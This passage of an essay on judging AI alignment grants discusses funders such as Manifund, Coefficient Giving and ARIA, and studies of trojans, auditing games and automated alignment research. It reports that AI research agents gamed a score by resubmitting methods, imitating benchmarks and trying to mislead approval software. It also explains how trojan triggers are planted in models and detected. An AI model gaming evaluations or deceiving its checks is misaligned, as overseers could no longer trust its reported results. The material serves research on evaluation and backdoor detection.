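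He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. That may be a selection effect, since they might have continued the work without the money, and the review included no comparison with rejected applicants.

Sempere kept his grant-by-grant ratings private because he feared that a mistaken public rating could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. He had a stronger reason for secrecy than DARPA did, because many of these grants went to individuals rather than companies. He showed the ratings to some of the fund's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful, but nobody else can check them.

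He rated about 3 per cent of the fund's grants. When its managers stepped down in 2026, EA Funds called the fund "highly impactful" and pointed to the organisations and people whose first funding came from it. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million, and has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact.

### Counting people and dollars

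Coefficient Giving most often cites the people it has helped to train. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, recalls a grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.)

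This is a better signal than the number of people trained, because alumni who stay in a field have usually given up other careers. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and the people it admits would often have entered the field anyway. If 80 of every 100 scholars work in AI safety and 60 of them would have done so without MATS, the programme added 20. Nobody outside MATS knows how many would have done so anyway, and the number could as easily be 30 or 75 as 60. At those admission rates, a cohort of 100 implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants, so many people must have narrowly missed a place and could serve as a comparison group.

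Some alumni work at organisations that Coefficient Giving funds, so a count of alumni jobs partly measures the funder's own spending, much as the Whitaker Foundation's count of departments did. Alumni at large AI companies and government institutes are better evidence, since those employers pay them from their own budgets.

The funder's annual reviews compare its results with its goals, and the main goals have often been about how much it gives. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* gives making more grants as the chief goal for 2016. Berger's letter reports that giving to technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and that the 2025 money went to over 200 grants. Giving more was a fair goal for a team that had started slowly, but it measures the funder's spending rather than what the grants achieved.

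Coefficient Giving acknowledges that moving money is not its ultimate goal, and calls the totals a proxy for the number of exciting opportunities its staff are finding. The proxy became harder to interpret in 2026 because the funder changed its procedures. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the officer who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, staff approved a first $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A rising total could reflect better proposals, faster paperwork or lighter scrutiny, and probably reflects all three.

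The staff also have knowledge that they do not publish. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient Giving staff, cites more than a decade of watching what grants achieved, with access to private information about grantees. This monitoring resembles the continuous management that DARPA relies on. The resulting knowledge may well be the best evidence anyone has about these grants, but outsiders cannot check it.

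### Manifund's return of 53 times

In 2026 Manifund tried to express the value of an early grant as a single number. The grant went to Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. According to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants worth $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

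Manifund treats Timaeus as though it were a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has regranted in total. It concludes that this could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, and that one success can justify the whole programme. This reasoning holds if the valuation is right and none of the other grants did serious harm.

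Coefficient Giving confirms that it approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant, but describes the money as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI, and does not mention Timaeus. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant is $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund counts the full $160 million.

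It also assumes that a project sells the same share of itself every year, which lets the share cancel out of the calculation. A real start-up's early investors would see their holding shrink each time it sold shares to new ones. If Timaeus had sold 20 per cent of itself each year, the 2023 investors would have kept

0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent

of their original share after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

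| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for the grant | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| Timaeus sells 20 per cent of itself each year | 27 times | $3.9 million |

In three of the four alternatives, the grant no longer pays for the whole programme, though it remains an excellent investment on paper.

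Manifund has good reasons for wanting such a measure. Donors who spot a good project early gain little influence from having been right, and non-profit funders play what Manifund calls "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay. A measure that rewards early donors could encourage them to give first. It is also based on a decision backed by real money, which is harder to fake than a grantee's report. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said the early money let the group start months sooner.

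The measure can be circular. Start-up investors may also follow one another, but eventually customers either buy the product or do not. In alignment, the $160 million reflects another funder's opinion about future results, and it is good evidence only if that opinion is reasonably independent of the first funder's.

Suppose one in five of the projects that an early funder backs is really valuable. A large funder with independent judgement later supports 60 per cent of the valuable projects and 10 per cent of the others. A large grant then raises the chance that a project is valuable from 20 to 60 per cent:

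0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

If the large funder shares the early funder's tastes and also supports 40 per cent of the others, the same calculation gives only 27 per cent. The size of the later grant and Manifund's return would be the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that these funders' judgements are linked. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* reports that the regrantors' published reasons for backing Timaeus were "helpful public evidence" when Timaeus applied to larger funders. Manifund also gave $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research, one of its staff mentioned the review in a post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. These few funders share grantees too: *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters.

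These links partly support Manifund's case, because a first grant that attracts larger ones has had a real effect. But the later money also partly reflects the first funder's endorsement, so it is not an independent check on whether that endorsement was right.

Manifund and Karnofsky also seem to disagree about what it means when a larger funder later supports a project. Manifund counts this as a success, but under Karnofsky's test, if the larger funder was bound to like the project, the early grant may have changed only the timing. Manifund (2025) tries to avoid this by asking regrantors for "local" grants that larger funders do not know about, and it argues that even a three-month head start could be very valuable when AI is advancing so fast. Timaeus received its next grant within months of its first, so the regrants probably brought its work forward rather than making it possible. The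 figure of 53 does not measure how valuable that head start was.

Manifund has better evidence for some of its other successes. It gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used it to release software for studying the inside of language models, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a related project. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have their own researchers and budgets, now use Neuronpedia's tools. Their choice to use a tool is better evidence of its quality than a grant is, just as the spread of the ultracentrifuge was evidence about Weaver's judgement. Manifund also gave $190,000 for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, which became the standard test among researchers trying to make models forget such knowledge.

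Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received $335,000 from regrantors in 2023. Manifund estimates a return of about ten times on those grants, based on what Apollo raised as a company in 2026. Investors who expect a profit are less likely to share the regrantors' tastes, but they judge commercial promise, which may differ from the value of the research.

Manifund chose its list of successes partly by having Claude, an AI model, rank its regrants in retrospect. It links to a record of every regrant, so an outsider could count the failures and repeat Sempere's exercise.

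### Two British programmes

The British government's programmes have had to explain their choices more formally. The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use of its results and strength of the team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 applicants received grants.

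The projects have barely begun, so the only results so far are about demand for the grants. UK AISI sees the scale and breadth of the applications as reason for optimism about the field. The breadth is encouraging, since the grantees include economists and mathematicians who might otherwise have worked on something else. But Raymond Fosdick warned the Rockefeller trustees in 1934 that institutions develop a zeal for whatever a foundation announces. It will take some years to see whether these researchers keep working on alignment after the grants end. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded will be a natural comparison group if AISI keeps track of them.

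ARIA has already changed its plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, which began with three parts: mathematical tools for proving that a system behaves safely, specialised AI that would use those tools, and applications in settings such as energy grids and supply chains. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition for the second part shortly before applications closed.

David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had exceeded his forecasts. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the abilities the programme needed soon without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team would be much less valuable. He already thought it more likely than not that he would fund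 none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

ARIA later also dropped the second round of applications in physical settings. Those projects were meant to show that developers could release powerful AI in a form with guaranteed limits, as a safer alternative to an open-ended chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. It shifted the funding towards cybersecurity and a broader set of mathematical tools, and published a revised plan in May 2026. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

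Of the judgements described here, ARIA's comes closest to answering what would happen without the money, which is the question that matters for a renewal. ARIA named the assumption that had failed and the evidence against it, and it acted before committing funds to a team. By contrast, ARPA ended its speech programme in 1976 mainly because money was short. Resolution reports that leading models can now make real progress in theoretical research, which supports ARIA's forecast, but Resolution is spending heavily on similar ideas and has an interest in saying so.

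The decision had drawbacks. Applicants had prepared bids for a competition that ARIA then cancelled, and the people who judged the plan had also designed and run it. ARIA let the existing application projects run to their planned end and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. It will be able to compare those projects with its forecasts, but it can't do the same for the specialised AI teams because it never chose any.

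## Which older practices suit alignment grants

When ARIA dropped part of its Safeguarded AI programme, it could check its forecasts about AI models against public measurements. Funders seldom have comparable measurements for judging whether an alignment grant worked. The field has no agreed measure of success, its results may be useful only if they arrive within a few years, and AI companies do much of the work, some of it in private. Each older way of judging grants depended on conditions that alignment research only partly meets.

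Which of two models is safer can depend on how they are tested. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 language models by how often they behaved unsafely, and repeats the ranking under different test conditions. Models near the top and bottom mostly kept their places. Seven models with average ranks between about sixth and tenth moved much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. A funder could therefore trust most benchmarks to identify a very unsafe model, but not to show that a grant had moved a model from eighth place to sixth.

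### Visits by officers who can run the code

Visits worked for the Rockefeller Foundation because scientists spoke openly to its officers, and because officers such as Warren Weaver stayed long enough to learn which of their judgements had been right. An officer who funds alignment research has fewer years to learn but can check much more of the work. Weaver could not have repeated George Beadle's experiments on bread mold, but much alignment research needs only software and a modest amount of computing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes about 1,600 methods of training small language models to behave better, each of which took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The code is published, so an officer who can program could rerun a method in an afternoon.

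This does not work inside companies. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody outside the company can repeat it without Anthropic's help. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether somebody else would do the work anyway, which was the Rockefeller officers' most useful question. An officer may pay a university group to invent a method that a company already uses. Asking company researchers before making a grant will help, though they may not be free to answer.

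### Exams in a field that moves quickly

ARPA could set a five-year target for speech recognition in 1971 because people would speak in much the same way in 1976. AI models change while alignment researchers study them. Suppose a grantee promises that by 2028, leading models will deceive their users half as often. The grantee could meet that target without having helped if companies change how they train their models. The 2028 models may also deceive users in ways that the grantee's test cannot detect.

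A fairer test would compare the same model with and without the grantee's method, using a model released after the grant began. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they developed their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then tried them on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over, which is encouraging, but leading commercial models are far larger than any of these.

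A funder that sets an exam also needs to be prepared to act on the result, which ARPA was not in 1976. When AI is changing this fast, it may be more useful to list what would make a project unnecessary and review the list every few months. ARIA's decision followed this logic, although ARIA had not set a stopping rule in advance.

### Shared tests with planted faults

DARPA's shared speech tests worked because everyone could agree on the right answer, which was whatever the speaker had said. There is no agreed answer for whether an AI model has dangerous aims, but researchers can create a test with a known answer by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

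IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's methods and results. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the early rounds, the testers trained models to recognize objects such as traffic signs. They added a coloured shape to some of the training pictures and gave those pictures the wrong label, so the model learned to misread a certain sign whenever the shape appeared but otherwise worked normally.

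Over the programme, the testers released 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They gave some to the research teams and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted detection software, and NIST, which had also scored DARPA's speech tests, ran it on machines with no internet connection. NIST limited how often teams could submit, and also ran their software on the public models to see how much of their success came from fitting examples they already knew.

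The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which is a good reason to fund several groups with different ideas. Adapting an image detector to text took a lot of extra work, and many detectors were fitted too closely to a single round. Removing a trojan completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

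A round on language models in April 2024 shows how misleading a perfect score can be. The testers measured the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Four teams scored 1 on the 12 hidden models. If half of these had trojans, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score only once in

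12! ÷ (6! × 6!) = 924

attempts, so the teams had probably found something real. The testers then ran the four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on answering questions, weaker triggers had made little difference. A funder who saw only the perfect scores could not have known which result to expect.

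The answer key was also uncertain in some cases, because some models it labeled clean had learned false associations during training, such as always linking cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these associations much like a planted trigger. A detector that flagged such a model was marked wrong, though it had arguably found a real flaw.

Hidden models and a neutral scorer suit research on narrow, well-defined faults, and alignment funders could copy both. But planted faults may not resemble the faults that people worry about. TrojAI's early rounds mostly used simple triggers, and Reese and colleagues leave to later research AI agents, advanced reasoning models and systems that behave well until they can safely turn on their users. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1 per cent, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

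In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a language model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists auditing games among the safety tasks that produce a number anyone can check. A funder can learn little about a method from a single game, because each team either finds the fault or does not, and a team may be lucky. A funder would need many games with different faults, and a company's cooperation to run them on the most capable models.

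### Rewarding only what can be measured

Once researchers agree on a score, they can raise it very quickly, and AI agents can now do much of the work. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, leaking private information, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a description of it, trained a small model and posted the score where the other four could see it.

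On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 0.5. One that closed 90 per cent on two of them and 5 per cent on the third would score

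(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34,

although its ordinary average is 0.62. An agent therefore gained little by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get there. The contest was not equal, because the researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.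 But the agents were cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five of them cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

for the full 48 hours, not counting the computing used for training. One researcher at $150 an hour cost $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the software that approved their plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating.

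A funder could reasonably choose to pay for measurable work, since the results come in days, but it risks paying for nothing else. As a made-up example, suppose that failures with benchmarks account for 30 per cent of the harm a model might do, and failures without benchmarks account for the other 70 per cent. A programme that halved the measurable failures would report a 50 per cent improvement but remove only 15 per cent of the harm. ARPA's speech exam gave its contractors the same incentive to focus on what was measured.

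Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. There is no benchmark for a failure nobody has discovered, and a failure that appears only during several days of work takes too long to measure hundreds of times. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Irving and colleagues, describes a worse possibility. Alignment research includes many loosely defined tasks that people find hard to check. If AI agents do that work, the results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading developers to believe wrongly that the next model is safe. Irving now leads Resolution, which works on such problems, so he has a stake in the argument. The argument still matters to funders, because a grant that produced such errors would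 look like a success.

One remedy is to treat a good new measure as a result in itself. IBM's measure of how hard a speech task is outlasted most of the systems that ARPA paid for. UK AISI asks applicants to its Alignment Project for benchmarks on tasks that have no single verifiable answer, such as giving advice on research. As frmsaul points out, people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

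### How far expert reviewers agree

Outside panels need reviewers who know the field, have no stake in the verdict and broadly agree on what counts as good work. Alignment has few experts who are not also grantees, applicants or company employees, and it is unclear how much they agree.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this directly. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often the members of one pair shared a preference between two proposals on the same question with each researcher in the other pair. Chance agreement would be about 50 per cent.

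| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident afterward. To build their test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. They limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

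The 77 per cent figure therefore applies to easy choices, and the 53 per cent figure is closer to what a funder faces when deciding between two respectable proposals. The reviewers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal (90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing every 15), and one reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Senior reviewers with a day to spend might agree more often, but agreement would not make them right, especially if they had all trained in the same few places.

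Language models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues point out that two of the models near chance, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best available on general tests of AI agents. Being good at carrying out tasks therefore does not seem to make a model good at judging research, at least on this small test.

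A funder can still use a panel to reject proposals that its members are confident are bad, but it should not expect the panel to rank the rest correctly. If reviewers barely agree about the middle of the list, the funder loses little by choosing among those proposals by lottery, and the proposals not drawn give it a fair comparison group.

### Counting people

When other employers paid the people in a field, counting those people was a good way to judge whether the funding had worked. Universities, for example, employed many biomedical engineers after the Whitaker Foundation's grants ended. This is partly true of alignment, because AI companies hire many of the people foundations train. But a new hire may work on safety for a year and then move to making the company's models more capable, and an outsider counting job titles might not notice.

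Counting people is also a good measure only if a shortage of researchers is holding the field back. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a human researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and no idea in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. On well-defined problems, extra researchers may soon add less than extra computing. People still have to choose problems, decide what to measure and make sense of surprising results, so a funder should care more about how many people can do those things than about the total number of researchers.

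MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, has tried to test this ability. In 2026, some 600 applicants reached the third stage for its empirical research groups, and about 394 of them took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether the test predicts how highly applicants are ranked. A funder would find it more useful to know whether the test predicts who does good research several years later. MATS could find out if it kept in touch with the people it turned down.

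### Why a small funder cannot run the trial it wants

The Markey Trust and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave evaluators plenty of people to compare and ten years or more of results. Alignment funders have neither. Suppose that 5 per cent of a funder's applicants would do something really important without a grant and 10 per cent would with one. The money doubles the success rate, which would be a splendid result. To detect it, the funder could draw lots among qualified applicants. It would usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people it needs in each group is

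*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.10 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. This gives

*n* = (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 435.

For the trial, the funder would have to make about 435 grants and turn away 435 equally good applicants. Even Coefficient Giving made only a little over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. In a recent call for research on testing AI models, Open Philanthropy expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million. At those sizes, the trial would cost between $87 million and about $2.2 billion.

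With about 50 people in each group, a funder could reliably detect only a rise in the success rate as large as from 5 to 25 per cent. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted applicants. If the success rate were 10 per cent for funded applicants and 5 per cent for the rest, it could expect about six successes in the first group and two in the second, a gap that luck could easily produce or hide.

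A funder can make the trial smaller by choosing a more common outcome.

| Outcome without a grant | With a grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |

The last row might describe the share of people who still work on alignment three years later. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time from hundreds of serious applicants, so it could run that trial within a cohort or two by drawing lots among applicants near its cutoff, but a fund that makes 20 grants a year could not. The trial also would not show whether the people who stayed had done anything important.

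AI companies complicate even a well-run trial, because a rejected applicant may take a job at one and do similar work there without publishing it. The funder would then count that person as a failure in the comparison group and overestimate what its grants had achieved.

### Forecasts recorded before the grant

A small funder can still test its own judgement by having the grant officer write down, before each grant, the probability of several results that a stranger could check on a set date. The officer might give a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory with its own money will use the method within two years, or a 60 per cent chance that another group will get the same result on a newer model. Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes predicted that they would want to renew a grant, but results like these are a better test because the officer's enthusiasm cannot bring them about.

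Someone outside the fund should score its forecasts. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method before training began, then froze the description so that the agent could not revise it to explain away the result. A separate program checked that the method matched the description. A fund could do much the same by sending its forecasts to an outsider on the day it approves a grant.

Forecasts produce evidence faster than a trial because each grant can supply several. A fund that makes 40 grants a year and writes five forecasts for each will have 200 to score. Suppose that 50 of them gave a 70 per cent chance. About 35 of those events should happen, and luck would typically move the total by

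√(50 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2.

If only 25 happened, the fund would know that its officers were too optimistic. With one- and two-year deadlines, it would learn this while it could still change its decisions, whereas it would need 11 years to make 435 grants. Forecasts about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together, so the fund would learn more from 50 forecasts spread over 50 grants than from 50 forecasts about ten grants.

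A good forecasting record shows that officers can predict what their grantees will do, but not that the work matters or that the money caused it. A fund can get some evidence about whether its money caused the work by following the applicants it declines. The officer estimates the chance that each one will do the work anyway, then checks a year or two later. Most of the scientists whom NIH turned down for a Pioneer Award did at least part of the work they had proposed. Declined applicants differ from grantees, so the best comparison is with those who only just missed a grant. If a fund expected 30 of 100 such applicants to do the work without its money and 60 did, it has probably been overestimating how much difference its grants make.
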